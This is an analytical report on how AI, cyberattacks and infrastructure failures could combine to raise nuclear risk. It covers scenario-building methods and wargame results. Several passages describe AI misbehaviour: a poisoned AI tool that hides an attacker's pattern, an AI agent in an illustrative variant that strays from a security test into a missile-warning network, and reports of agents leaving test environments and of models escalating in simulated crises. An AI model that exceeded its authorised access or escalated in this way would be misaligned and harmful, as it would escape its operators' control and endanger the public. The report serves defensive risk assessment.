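Computers have helped with missile warning for decades. Hays (2026) recounts in *On the Precipice* that American air defences used large computers to process radar data in the 1950s, and that by the 1970s software could pick out a missile's heat from the background. It is unclear how much these systems now use newer forms of AI, which learn from data instead of following rules that people wrote.

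In February 2025, 30 specialists from government, universities and research groups discussed AI in nuclear command systems at an unclassified workshop. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025), the United States uses older, rule-based AI to combine early-warning data and is probably exploring machine learning. Public information doesn't show whether it uses generative AI, the kind that writes text. Participants knew of no agreed American guidance on where AI should be allowed, and some noted that much of the equipment was too old to run AI.

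Later accounts suggest slow progress on nuclear AI. Hays wrote in January 2026 that US Strategic Command was exploring AI to speed up human decisions, but that the United States had not explicitly decided to use it at NC3's critical decision points. In June, Scharre and Depp (2026) said that nuclear AI was "taking a back seat" to other Pentagon priorities, although work continued on uses such as protecting NC3 from hackers. These accounts all rely on public information, so they could be wrong if a classified programme exists.

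AI has moved faster into the intelligence that informs nuclear decisions. Scharre and Depp report that the Pentagon used it for intelligence analysis and planning in recent operations in Iran. Computer Weekly's *AI chooses nuclear escalation in 95% of simulated crises* says most of the American armed forces use Anthropic's Claude daily, paired with the military's Maven analysis system. The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* reports growing use of AI to predict a launch, part of an approach called "left of launch". The article's tone is openly alarmed, and the contracts and official statements it cites are better evidence of what the Pentagon wants than of what works.

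A president could therefore hear an AI-assisted judgement about a rival's intentions long before any missile appears on a warning display, and an assessor who looks for AI only inside NC3 would miss this use of AI.

### How an AI summary could hide or expose false data

CNAS's *Averting AI Armageddon* (2025), from a Washington think tank, identifies the danger of AI becoming a single point of failure as one of the main influences on nuclear risk. A tool that summarises many sources could become one. In the invented crisis, suppose the intruder adds three false missile tracks to the data from one radar. A summary could hide the problem in these steps:

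1. The radar reports three missiles, but the infrared satellites have seen no launch.
2. Software combines the two sources into one estimate, a "possible attack" with an illustrative confidence of 60%. The disagreement has disappeared into the number.
3. A language model writes a briefing that links the possible attack to the blackout and the break-in, which makes all three look like parts of one plan.
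4. An intelligence office, working from the same combined estimate, reaches the same conclusion. The duty officer counts it as a second source.
5. The leader hears two reports that agree, and neither mentions that the satellites saw nothing.

The rule that two kinds of sensor must confirm an attack protects the leader only if someone still sees the two results separately.

AI could also expose the false tracks. A tool that compared the sources before combining them could report that one radar shows missiles whose launch no satellite detected, and that the radar is connected to the network where staff found an intruder. The leader would then have a good reason to wait. Similarly, Schneider argues that in a large network with many independent sensors, software can identify and discard a few false reports, so an attacker would struggle to change the overall picture by corrupting one sensor.

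This protection fails if the intruder changes the data after the software has combined them, because every display will then agree. It may also fail if an attacker has tampered with the AI. The Federation of American Scientists warns of data poisoning, in which someone corrupts the examples a model learns from. A poisoned tool might work well in every test and miss only the pattern the attacker wants hidden. At least one check, such as a phone call to the radar crew, should therefore bypass the tool.

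Frequent false warnings of tampering would also be a problem, because staff would probably learn to ignore them. Suppose, for illustration, that a tool examines 2,000 tracks a day and wrongly flags 0.5% of them, while real tampering happens once in ten years. Staff would see ten false warnings a day, or about 36,500 for each real one. An assessor should ask how often the tool gives false warnings as well as how often it detects real tampering.

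### How decision time affects checking

AI in warning systems could give leaders more time to think by speeding up analysis, as its supporters often argue, but this depends on how people use the time saved.

In an illustrative case, a leader has 12 minutes between the first alert and the last moment an order could reach the forces in time. Staff need seven minutes to prepare a briefing, which leaves five. Checking the raw data with the radar crew takes six minutes, so nobody does it. If an AI tool writes the briefing in one minute, 11 minutes remain, which is enough for the check. But if commanders come to expect a decision within five minutes of any briefing, there is again no time for the check, and the leader decides at minute six instead of minute 12.

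Participants in the Federation of American Scientists' workshop also worried that quick analysis might encourage quick decisions and speed up a conflict. They pointed out that governments can gain decision time without AI, for example by changing their nuclear doctrine. Time pressure may also change the advice AI gives. Computer Weekly reports that in simulated crises at King's College London, GPT-5.2 escalated sharply once researchers set explicit deadlines.

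Hays compares the danger to the American cruiser *Vincennes* shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988, which killed all 290 people aboard. He warns that automation can push people to skip necessary checks. But the Navy's own investigation found that the ship's computers had correctly tracked the airliner climbing, while crew members under stress reported that it was descending towards them. The accurate data did not prevent the mistake because nobody with authority to fire compared it with the crew's reports.

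### What promises of human control cover

In November 2024, presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Britain and France had already made similar statements, so Russia is the only one of the five largest established nuclear powers that has not. Scharre and Depp, who had called for such a step, consider the agreement a valuable beginning. ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, a conversation with two former American arms control officials, also presents it as only a starting point.

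The agreement rejects a machine that could decide on its own to launch nuclear weapons. This is useful because a state that suspected its rival of building one might feel pressure to build its own. However, the agreement is a political statement with no inspections, and the Federation of American Scientists found no shared understanding of what human control means in practice.

A month later, the US Congress adopted a policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards. The law lists the functioning of weapons, the validation of communications from command authorities, and the need for positive human action to carry out a president's decision. These all concern the weapons or the orders sent to them. The law doesn't mention the reliability of the warnings and assessments the president receives before deciding.

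The American policy of keeping a human "in the loop" extends to informing the president's decision. But a president could order a launch after seeing the false radar tracks in the invented crisis without breaking any of these promises, because humans would have controlled every step.

A commitment on reliability would have to specify which sources a person must see separately and how much time that person must have to question them. Other states would struggle to verify it, because no government is likely to let a rival inspect its warning centre. A government could still test its own systems, for example through a fail-safe review, which is a periodic independent check of its protections against mistaken or unauthorised nuclear use.

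### Whether Claude Mythos makes nuclear arsenals hackable

An American official confirmed only that an Anthropic Mythos model had found vulnerabilities in classified systems, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026). Senator Mark Warner made a stronger claim at a Senate hearing on 11 June 2026, saying that Claude Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours. He attributed this to the head of the National Security Agency (NSA), but the NSA declined to comment, and the public evidence is weaker than his claim.

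Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test*, reports that the findings came from a government test, not an outside attack. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US gov systems* adds that it was unclear whether anyone could have used the flaws immediately. None of these accounts identifies a nuclear command system among the targets. Classified systems vary widely and include networks that mainly carry secret email and documents.

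The evidence that Mythos finds flaws in ordinary software is much stronger. In ChinaTalk's *Mythos and National Power*, Ben Buchanan, a former White House adviser who now advises Anthropic, describes flaws it found in code that the main operating systems and browsers use. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years. The Associated Press reported that more than 100 security specialists later described the Mythos models as "quite good" at this work but not uniquely so. The specialists were asking the government to lift restrictions on the models, so they had a reason to play down the danger. If they are right, though, restricting Mythos alone would not remove that danger.

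An attacker who wanted to interfere with nuclear command would have to do much more than find a flaw.

| What the attacker needs | Public evidence that AI provides it |
|---|---|
| A flaw in widely used software | Strong |
| Knowledge that the nuclear system uses that software | None, and many systems are old or custom-built |
| A way into a system isolated from the internet | None |
| An understanding of how the system and its operators behave | Little, though AI could help analyse stolen documents |
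| An effect that backups and human checks don't undo | None |

Lindsay wrote before such models existed, but most of the obstacles he describes are not about finding flaws. An attack on NC3 needs long reconnaissance, detailed knowledge of the equipment, rehearsal, and some idea of how the people on the other side will react. Stuxnet took years to prepare, and he considers its target, an enrichment plant, easier to attack than a working nuclear deterrent.

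Suppose, for illustration, that an attacker has a 40% chance of finding a usable flaw, a 5% chance of then reaching the isolated system and a 10% chance of then causing a lasting effect. The overall chance is 0.2%. If AI made finding a flaw certain, the overall chance would rise to only 0.5%. If AI instead raised the chance of reaching the system to 20%, with the other figures unchanged, it would rise to 0.8%. The assessor should therefore look for evidence about access, such as attacks through suppliers, and give it more weight than new counts of software flaws.

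The protection may weaken with time. Hays notes that the United States is replacing old analogue equipment with digital systems, which could bring more common software and its flaws into NC3. Contractors and intelligence offices are easier for attackers to reach than a command centre. Mythos and similar models probably already increase the risk that attackers will spy on those organisations or introduce false information through them. However, the government's test shows that defenders of classified systems are using the models too.

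War on the Rocks' *Anthropic's Nuclear Bomb* argues more broadly that Mythos could give nearly anyone a power to coerce that only the strongest governments used to have. Gartzke and Lindsay's argument is a reason to doubt this, because an attacker who reveals a flaw to make a threat also shows the victim what to repair. The claim is more convincing for power and water companies, which may need months to install a fix, than for a nuclear command system whose owner would treat the repair as an emergency.

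Even an exaggerated claim could affect a crisis. Officials in a rival capital can read Warner's remark and may conclude that a country whose own secret systems failed a test in hours could break into theirs. US officials would struggle to reassure them, because showing what US tools can and can't reach would sacrifice any advantage those tools gave. In the invented crisis, the assessor should therefore record what each leader believes about AI hacking separately from what attackers can do. A leader who already doubts that the missiles will respond to an order is more likely to see a break-in at the warning centre as the start of an attack.

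## Choosing and writing the joint scenarios

A scenario is a sequence of events that leads from a starting condition to a harm or a decision. An assessor can build hundreds of them from the dependency map and the evidence on attackers and leaders, but a team can study only a few properly. *Polyscene* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi, 2026) sets out the criteria analysts commonly use to judge scenarios. Each scenario should be possible, though not necessarily likely, and consistent with itself. It should also bear on a decision the reader has to make and challenge the reader's expectations. The scenarios in a set should differ in structure, because variations on the same story add little.

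### From combinations to a shortlist

The assessor first lists the options for each element of a scenario. The lists and counts here are illustrative.

| Element | Options |
|---|---|
| Who intended the attack | The rival state, another state, a non-state group, nobody |
| Starting condition | Calm, crisis, conventional war |
| Systems affected | Power and NC3, water and NC3, power and water, all three |
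| Role of AI | None, attacker's tool, part of a military or utility system, source of false information, agent acting outside its instructions |

These options give 240 combinations (4 × 3 × 4 × 5), but some contradict themselves. An attack that somebody intended can't be the work of an agent acting outside its instructions, and one that nobody intended has no attacker to use AI as a tool. Removing these combinations leaves 192.

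Which combinations to cut next depends on the decision the reader has to make. A government deciding how to protect a missile-warning centre can drop the combinations that leave out NC3, leaving 144. It can then reduce the number to 96 by dropping the calm years, which contributed almost nothing to the joint probability in the earlier worked example.

Many of the 96 would look the same to a leader, who can't tell at first whether the rival or another state sent an intruder. The assessor should therefore group them by mechanism, meaning what makes the failures coincide and what makes the coincidence dangerous. The table also assumes one actor per combination, so the assessor should ask whether different actors could cause the separate failures. For the invented country, this produces a main scenario and two variants:

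- *Main scenario*: a leader misreads ordinary spying because an unrelated attack cuts the power at the same time.
- *Water variant*: a civil emergency uses up the attention and supplies that the crisis also needs.
- *Agent variant*: no government can explain the intrusion because no government ordered it.

The list of scenarios leaves out a machine that launches nuclear weapons by itself. The AI Frontiers commentary *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) argues that researchers and policymakers fixate on that fear and neglect more realistic threats. Most readers have also seen the idea many times, so it would do little to challenge their expectations.

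Checking lists of options can't catch contradictions in the order of events. Abdelwahed and colleagues give the example of an oil cartel that imposes an embargo and later splits up. Both events are possible, but the embargo can't continue after the split. In the invented country, a story in which the warning centre overheats an hour after losing mains water would contradict the dependency map, because the centre's tank lasts 48 hours.

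Software can help find scenarios. Abdelwahed and colleagues wrote a program that takes a starting situation and a set of possible events and finds every outcome reachable within a fixed number of events. They gave it six countries as they stood on 1 January 2021 and allowed five events. The six countries form 15 pairs, each of which could be at war or at peace, so there are 32,768 combinations, but the program found only eight reachable outcomes. Five of the pairs were at war in at least one of these outcomes, which included all three wars that broke out among the countries in the next five years. This result is encouraging, but the researchers published in 2026 and knew about those wars when they tested the program. In a second test, on shipping, the program missed factory stoppages that followed the diversion of ships from the Red Sea.

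*Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) warns that studying specific threats can give the false impression that fixing them one by one is enough. Any short list of scenarios carries this risk, however the assessor picks them. Each scenario should therefore represent a general mechanism, and a safeguard that works only against the exact events described should get little credit.

### Which events make each other likelier

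An interaction table records how each event would change the chance of the others. The entries below are illustrative judgements about the invented country.

| If this happens | Crisis | Blackout | Water failure | NC3 intrusion | AI-generated false information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crisis | – | Likelier | Likelier | Could go either way | Likelier |
| Blackout | Slightly likelier | – | Much likelier | Little effect | Likelier |
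| Water failure | Slightly likelier | Little effect | – | Little effect | Likelier |
| NC3 intrusion, once discovered | Likelier | Rarer | Rarer | – | Little effect |
| AI-generated false information | Likelier | Little effect | Slightly likelier | Slightly likelier | – |

The entries differ across the diagonal because one event can affect another much more than the reverse. A blackout stops pumps within minutes, but a water outage rarely causes a blackout. A crisis could make intrusions into NC3 more or less likely, because a rival wants more information but may fear provoking a war. Discovering an intrusion makes later attacks on utilities rarer only if the government warns the utilities and they disconnect vulnerable controllers. False information can also have physical effects. A rumour that someone has poisoned the water could lead residents to fill every container they own and drain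 the town's tanks.

The evidence for these entries varies. The effect of a blackout on water is well documented, but the evidence for how an NC3 intrusion would affect a crisis is expert argument. Wan (2025), in *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026*, writes that growing interaction between nuclear and non-nuclear capabilities can make the reasons for an operation unclear, which invites miscalculation. The link from false information to intrusion is based on a forecast by experts at a July 2025 roundtable, described in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, Cyber, and Global Risk* (2026). They expected AI to strengthen impersonation, and an intruder could use a forged voice to get a password. The rest of the false-information row is based mostly on reasoning, not on actual cases.

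The cross-impact balance method turns such a table into scores. In a simplified example, a crisis adds 2 points to the score for a blackout, and a discovered intrusion subtracts 3 because it puts utilities on guard. The total is −1, so the method would treat "crisis, discovered intrusion, no blackout" as the consistent combination.

An assessor of rare disasters shouldn't delete combinations just because they score badly, since the method identifies only the combinations that the judgements support, not everything that could happen. A negative score shows where the story needs an explanation, such as that the government kept the intrusion secret from the utilities or, as in the main scenario, that staff found it only after the power went out. *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance* (2026) notes that a combination can also score well and still make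 an incoherent story.

### Setting the background

The options so far leave out the wider world in which a crisis happens. In April 2025, the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, brought more than 60 officials, technical experts and civil society participants to Washington to discuss AI in NC3. IST's *AI, NC3, and Strategic Stability* bases its scenarios on uncertainty about how far states will integrate AI into NC3 and how strong the international rules on it will be. Participants worked through four hypothetical worlds.

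| World | Use of AI in NC3 | International rules |
|---|---|---|
| AI Stability Zone | Deep | Strong, after near misses blamed on AI errors |
| AI Arms Race | Deep and fast | None |
| Human-Controlled Stability | Limited to support such as logistics and maintenance | Shared restraint that is hard to verify |
| Asymmetric Instability | Cautious in the United States and China, aggressive in Russia, Pakistan and North Korea | Not enforceable |

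The exercise produced these four descriptions and 18 discussion questions that other groups can reuse. The Institute for Security and Technology's account of the day, *Bridging the Policy, Military, and Technology Fields* (2025), doesn't report what the groups concluded about each world. It does quote the institute's chief executive, Philip Reiner, who said its wider work on the subject had found that military purchasing can't keep up with innovation and that NC3 operators hesitate to adopt powerful new tools because they doubt the quality of the data. He still expects AI to enter many NC3 subsystems over time.

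The four worlds are useful as backgrounds for a joint assessment. They describe lasting conditions rather than a chain of events, and none includes a power or water failure. An assessor can run the same blackout and intrusion in two worlds and see what changes. For example, staff read the warning data themselves in Human-Controlled Stability, while in AI Arms Race software might already have interpreted it and each side would expect the other to decide quickly.

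In the first set of questions, each group has to list the 8 to 10 decisions or events that would have to happen by 2030 for its world to emerge. This is a good check on plausibility, and an assessor could ask the same about any background. The instructions also tell participants not to "fight the scenario", which helps a one-day discussion among people with different expertise. In an assessment, however, the grid engineers should challenge the scenario as hard as they can before anyone relies on it.

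The main scenario uses a background close to the present, with some AI in intelligence work, little in NC3 itself and no binding rules.

### Linking the steps from hazard to harm

In *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, Ze Shen Chin breaks each risk into a hazard, an event and a consequence, and draws a flowchart of one possible route from the first to the last. The paper produced six such flowcharts but no probabilities. Two of them are relevant here:

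- *Cyber offence*: a model with offensive cyber skills is the hazard, an attack is the event, and the consequences include damaged infrastructure and more international conflict.
- *Geopolitical risk*: an unstable international environment is the hazard, almost anything could be the triggering event, and the consequence is war.

Chin treats cyber offence and geopolitical risk separately, but an assessor can join them by using the consequence of the cyberattack as the trigger in the geopolitical pathway. Chin classes cyber offence as intentional and linear, and geopolitical risk as unintentional and non-linear, meaning that feedback between events can amplify them. The joined scenario therefore needs the most detail at the point where a leader starts interpreting the damage, because from then on the results are no longer what people intended.

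Chin also pairs each risk with a historical precedent and notes the differences. Doing the same for the invented scenario quickly shows which of its steps are poorly supported. The blackouts in Ukraine are a close precedent for the power cut, but there is no publicly known case of a leader discovering an intruder in a missile-warning centre during a blackout.

### Keeping writers and estimators apart

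*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes pairing people who write catastrophe scenarios with a separate group who estimate how likely each one is and how much it would cost. The proposal builds on an American terrorism insurance programme that gives insurers a detailed account of an imaginary attack, such as a radioactive car bomb at a named street corner in Atlanta, and asks them to estimate their losses.

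In the proposed process, an agency writes one detailed scenario and sends it to a community of estimators, such as insurance underwriters. The estimators give a probability and a loss for the scenario, and update their figures for disasters that have happened. The agency then combines the estimates, publishes them with the scenario and writes another. The agency should keep writing scenarios as long as the expected benefit of one more exceeds its cost.

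The argument for the process rests on a simple calculation. If a type of disaster happens at a rate of λ per year and causes an average loss of ξ, its expected yearly loss is λ × ξ. An analyst who relies on past events would have only a probability π of noticing a disaster that hasn't happened yet, so they would underestimate the loss by (1 − π) × λ × ξ on average. With illustrative values of 0.001 for λ, 10,000 units for ξ and 0.3 for π, the expected loss is 10 units a year, and the analyst would miss 7 of them on average.

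Carpenter and colleagues did not test their theory in a trial. Their calculation measures the analyst's error against the estimators' own figures and assumes that mistakes in the estimated losses average out to zero. If vivid stories make estimators systematically too pessimistic, the process could add error instead of removing it. Their main protection is the separation of roles, since someone who didn't write a story has less reason to defend it. They add that a government shouldn't adopt the strictest possible policy just because an exercise produced a horrifying result.

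The basic model also assumes that disasters are independent, and the purpose of a joint assessment is to question that assumption. Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that real risks can be correlated and cascade, and give damage to power grids as an example, but they leave modelling this for later.

A joint assessment can still borrow two of their ideas. The scenario team should hand its work to a different team for estimation. Each scenario should contain at least one pivotal event, a point where a different action would have prevented the disaster, because that is where a safeguard can help. Publishing everything would be unwise for this subject, though, because, as Carpenter and colleagues warn, malicious actors might learn from the scenarios too.

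### The main scenario

The scenario is invented and its times are illustrative. The middle column shows what really happens, which only the assessor knows, and the last column shows what the leader knows.

| Time | What happens | What the leader knows |
|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | Warships of the two states collide, and both put some forces on alert | The collision and both alerts |
| Day 3 | Hackers who support the rival but take no orders from it enter the grid company's office network | Nothing |
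| Day 12, 02:00 | The hackers shut down a substation. A district and the nuclear base lose mains power, and the base's generators start | By 02:20, that the base is on backup power for an unknown reason |
| 04:00 | Staff who are checking the warning centre's network because of the blackout find spying software. The rival installed it two months before the crisis. All sensors work normally | By 05:00, that someone has broken into the warning centre. The briefing leaves out the software's age |
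| 06:00 | The hackers release an AI-generated recording of a rival general claiming credit for the blackout. The rival denies it | The recording and the denial. Analysts need a day to test the recording |
| 06:30 | The leader puts missile crews on higher alert, and the rival responds by moving its mobile launchers out of their bases | By 07:30, that the launchers are moving, but not why |
| 08:00 | Mains power returns, and the leader meets advisers | Four alarming reports that seem to fit one plan |

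Of the reports, only the recording is false. The leader misunderstands the situation because the reports leave out how the events are related. The spying began before the crisis, the hackers acted on their own, and the launchers moved in response to the leader's own order. The launcher movement is part of a feedback loop in which each side's precautions look to the other like preparation for an attack.

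A utility would record the blackout as fairly minor. It lasts six hours, as in Ukraine in 2015, and ends before the leader has to decide.

Several events could change the scenario's outcome. The grid company has nine days to notice the hackers. A briefing that gave the software's age would suggest spying rather than an imminent strike. A call to the rival before 06:30 might prevent the exchange of alerts, especially if the rival were willing to admit the spying.

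The scenario stops at 08:00, before the leader decides whether to wait, call the rival, raise the alert further or order a strike. The assessor should test people to see how they choose rather than write the choice into the story.

### Variant with a water emergency

In this variant, the hackers also disable the automatic controls at the water treatment plant at 02:00. A winter storm keeps repair crews away, so the blackout lasts 96 hours. The plant then follows the earlier illustrative timetable. The town uses its stored water until staff start the plant by hand at 08:00. They can't confirm the disinfectant dose is right, so the utility tells residents to boil their water just as the leader's meeting begins.

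The plant's fuel runs out at 16:00 on day 13, and by 22:00 the taps are dry. Hospitals start moving patients, and the town asks the army for water trucks. The emergency changes the crisis in several ways:

- *Motive*: an attack that only cut power to a base could be a military move, but one that also deprives a town of water looks like an attack on the public, and the leader comes under pressure to respond.
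- *Attention*: the same few officials now have to manage an evacuation and a nuclear alert.
- *Supplies*: the plant, the hospitals and the base all want the same fuel deliveries.

The armed forces may need help from civilian agencies that are already overstretched. One recommendation reported by The Sociable, a technology news site, is that the Pentagon work out in advance what support it would need from other agencies, local governments and companies in a national emergency.

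The most dangerous moment may come almost four days after the attack, at 22:00 on day 15, when the warning centre's own water tank runs dry and the centre has to shut down some of its computers. A leader who has spent those days suspecting an attack could mistake the resulting gaps in missile warning for the start of one. An engineer with the dependency map could explain the gaps in a minute, but only if someone asks.

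### Variant with an AI agent that no state directed

In this version, the blackout and the recording happen as before, but the rival has not broken into the warning centre. A security company in a third country has told an AI agent to test the defences of a client that supplies parts to the military. The agent follows a connection from the supplier into the warning centre's network, though the company did not intend it to. According to POWER's *Minutes to Exploit—Months to Recover*, agents have already left test environments and broken into outside systems, apparently without malicious direction, though none is publicly known to have reached a nuclear system.

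The crisis is a common cause here too, because military suppliers have good reason to order more security tests when tension rises.

Staff would find different evidence. In the main scenario, the software has sat quietly in the network for two months, which points to spying. The agent arrived that night and is still trying new routes when staff find it, which looks much more like sabotage timed to match the blackout.

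The rival also loses a way to calm the leader. In the main scenario, it could admit that it had been spying. In this variant, it can truthfully deny the intrusion but can't explain it. The only people who could explain it work for a company that a hotline between the two leaders wouldn't reach, and that company may not know what its agent has done or may fear the legal consequences of saying so.

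This kind of scenario is no longer unusual in policy work. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of a RAND exercise in which participants, playing senior American security officials, had to respond to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. The variant here needs only one agent and one mistaken connection, so it assumes far less about what AI can do. The Federation of American Scientists' roundtable report also lists agent-driven scenarios among its options for cyber exercises, because such threats may be faster, more autonomous and harder to attribute.

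### Common faults

Some scenarios work only if a single attacker controls the grid, the water plant, the warning centre and the news, and never makes a mistake. To check for this fault, the assessor can list every ability the attacker needs and then remove one. If the scenario no longer works, its probability depends on an attacker who may not exist. The main scenario passes this test fairly well, since the hackers need no access to nuclear systems and the spies have no part in the blackout.

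A joint scenario can sometimes reasonably feature a single capable attacker. *Red Kraken*, an account of a Taiwan crisis game from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, concludes that Beijing could combine long-term access, selective disruption and altered data to slow American mobilisation while keeping its role ambiguous. But the attacker in the game, an AI agent, had to adapt to the defenders' choices by shifting towards whatever they had protected less. An attacker in a written scenario should face the same limits.

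**Defenders who do nothing.** A scenario has this fault if no engineer, guard or official in its timetable succeeds at anything. Touzet and colleagues describe a risk scenario as a chain that includes the attack, whether each barrier holds, and how the system responds. *Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams to Hybrid Threat Modeling* (2026) grades attacks on infrastructure by the defender's performance. The result is massive disruption if the defender can neither detect the attack nor recover well, substantial losses if it partly copes, and little effect if it detects the attack early or recovers quickly. An assessor can write all three versions of each attack. If the grid company in the main scenario catches the hackers on day 8, the leader learns of an attempted attack during a crisis but never has to interpret a blackout.

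To check whether AI changes anything in a scenario, writers can delete every mention of it and see which steps still work. Participants in the Federation of American Scientists' roundtable agreed in July 2025 that attackers mostly used AI to improve techniques they already had. The incidents of 2026 suggest that this is no longer true of some attackers, but it is still a reason to ask what AI adds to each step. In the main scenario, AI matters a great deal to the blackout, because the hackers prepare it in nine days with the help of an AI model and would otherwise have missed the crisis. AI matters less to the recording, since a skilled impressionist could have made one. The incomplete briefing at 05:00 doesn't need AI, because a tired officer could easily leave out a date.

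A writer who has decided that the scenario ends in nuclear war will make people do whatever leads there. A leader ignores a reassuring call, or an adviser who knows the answer stays silent, only because the plot requires it. Working backwards can still be a sound method. A fault tree also starts from an unwanted event, but as *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) explains, it looks for all the combinations of causes that could produce that event, while a writer with a fixed ending needs only one. One remedy is to give the first half of the timetable to someone who hasn't seen the rest and ask how it would most likely continue. For the main scenario, the usual answer should be that the crisis ends peacefully, since leaders have been cautious in past nuclear false alarms. The assessor should keep that continuation in the set of scenarios because it shows which actions prevented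 the disaster.

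## Testing how decision-makers respond in wargames and exercises

The main scenario stops at 08:00, before the leader decides what to do. There is no real case to learn from, so an assessor who wants evidence about the decision has to put people in an invented crisis. In a wargame, players take the roles of decision-makers and respond to events that the organisers supply. A single game is weak evidence, because another group might have chosen differently. But if organisers run the same game many times and change one feature between runs, they can learn what difference that feature makes.

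### The 580-player experiment

For *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (2023), Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer ran a wargame with 580 players in 115 teams. They held it at military colleges, universities and a nuclear weapons laboratory in the United States; in Norway, Thailand and Argentina; and online. The archive record, Schneider's *International Crisis Stability War Game*, dates the series to 2017–2020.

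Each team of four to six players acted as the cabinet of "Our State", a nuclear power with an equally strong neighbour called "Other State". In the first crisis, Other State stirs up a revolt in a border region, claims the territory and says it will defend it by any means, including nuclear weapons. In the second, Other State invades, mobilises its nuclear forces and considers using them first. For each crisis, the team wrote a plan and chose from a list of 16 actions, and each player then answered a survey about the reasons for the team's choices.

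The organisers randomly assigned each team to one of four groups, which differed in two facts:

- *Exploit*: Our State has a way to hack Other State's NC3. It will probably work, and would stop Other State launching nuclear weapons for an unknown length of time.
- *Vulnerability*: Other State has the same kind of exploit against Our State.

The descriptions of the two used almost the same words, including the same warnings about what nobody knew.

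| Group | Teams on nuclear alert, first crisis | Teams using nuclear weapons, second crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Exploit only | 41% | 21% |
| Exploit and vulnerability | 38% | 11% |
| Vulnerability only | 28% | 0% |
| Neither | 28% | 0% |

Across all the groups, the share of teams that put nuclear forces on alert rose from 33% in the first crisis to 81% in the second. The share that used nuclear weapons rose from zero to 9%.

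On the teams with only a vulnerability, about 60% of players in the first crisis and 48% in the second said the weakness made them more restrained about nuclear weapons. Some doubted that their own weapons would work, so they saw a nuclear threat as a bluff that was too risky to make. No team's plan gave fear of the vulnerability as a reason for using nuclear weapons. Much of the earlier literature had predicted instead that a state would be tempted to use its nuclear weapons early if it feared losing control of them.

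Some teams protected themselves in ways that created new dangers. They gave lower-ranking commanders authority to launch, or planned to automate the launch, so that an attack on NC3 couldn't stop them from retaliating. One team told its commanders to retaliate with nuclear weapons after either a nuclear attack or a successful attack on NC3, and planned to tell Other State about this order. Schneider and colleagues say many teams took measures like these but don't give a number.

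Such an order would be very dangerous in the invented crisis. A commander whose base is running on generators, and who hears that someone has broken into the warning centre, might decide that an attack on NC3 had already succeeded. If a fault caused an automated system to launch a weapon, that would be accidental use.

Players with the exploit were bolder. In the second crisis, 82% of teams with only the exploit used it, as did 92% of teams that also had a vulnerability. Many players thought hacking was less escalatory than other options because it was covert. Forty-three teams planned a counterforce campaign to destroy or disable the enemy's nuclear weapons, and 39 of them included a cyberattack on NC3. Nineteen of those 39 combined it with attacks by other means, such as air strikes. These results fit Gartzke and Lindsay's argument that a secret advantage encourages a state to act before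 the advantage disappears.

The players also seem to have been overconfident. More than 30% of the teams without an exploit included one in their plans for the second crisis, although nothing in their briefing suggested they had one.

The result is a reason to study the rival's leaders in the invented crisis, as well as the leader who receives the four alarming reports. The rival's leaders might take risks they would otherwise avoid if their officers believe their spying software could also disable the warning centre.

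### How much the experiment shows

Of the 115 teams, 97 played the second crisis, and nine of those used nuclear weapons. All nine had the exploit, although only about half of the teams did. If the exploit made no difference, there would be less than a 1% chance of this pattern, so the effect is probably real, at least for these players. The gap between 21% and 11% among teams with the exploit is much less certain, because it reflects a difference of only two or three teams. The lack of nuclear use in the two groups without an exploit doesn't prove that the risk there is zero, because with about 46 teams, a true rate as high as 6% could still produce no cases.

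The organisers made the exploit far more powerful than a real one is likely to be. They reasoned that if even this exploit had no effect on the players, a weaker one wouldn't either. But the exploit did affect them, so we can't infer from the experiment how players would treat a tool that might disable one link among many. Schneider's later work on network design suggests that this is the kind of tool an attacker would usually have.

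Teams also had no live opponent, so they never saw Other State retaliate, apologise or back down in response to their plans. The game therefore couldn't produce the feedback loop in the main scenario. Having no opponent made the teams' results easy to compare, but it may have made bold plans look less risky than they really would be.

Most players were not national leaders. Over half had at least 15 years of professional experience, but only 16% described themselves as having nuclear expertise. Six of the 48 teams with a nuclear expert used nuclear weapons, compared with three of the other 49. These results don't suggest that specialists were safer, but the numbers are too small to show that experts are more aggressive. Real leaders might also be more cautious than the players, because a three-hour game can't create the responsibility a president would feel.

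For this assessment, the biggest gap is that the experiment didn't test whether teams would misread events. The briefing stated plainly whether the enemy could attack their NC3, and teams never had to work out whether an intruder was a spy or a saboteur, or whether a blackout was connected to the intrusion.

### What infrastructure exercises add

Exercises on power and water have mostly tested how companies and governments would respond to an attack. In July 2017, the same three researchers ran a game at the US Naval War College for about 125 people, including senior leaders from infrastructure companies. Their report, *Navy–Private Sector Critical Infrastructure War Game 2017*, describes 66 cyberattacks on 14 sectors. In the game's scenario, a hostile state without nuclear weapons carried out half of them and an extremist group the rest. The organisers wanted to know when a cyberattack becomes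 a national security matter and when the military should get involved.

Attacks on civilian nuclear facilities and on sectors that many others depend on were the most likely to become a national security matter. The report recommends that the government concentrate on energy, transport, communications, water and nuclear facilities. Attacks on some other sectors killed people in the game, but their effects mostly stayed within one sector and were less likely to cause a national crisis. None of the attacks on water directly killed anyone, because the organisers had removed fatal attacks from sectors where they thought players would find them unrealistic. Players therefore treated water as critical largely because of what depended on it, which supports starting an assessment with a dependency map.

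Companies mostly wanted to repair their own networks, using threat information from the Department of Homeland Security and the FBI. Once an attack caused physical damage or deaths, they turned to local emergency services and the National Guard. They wanted the armed forces to stop attackers before a major campaign and to deter them by threatening retaliation.

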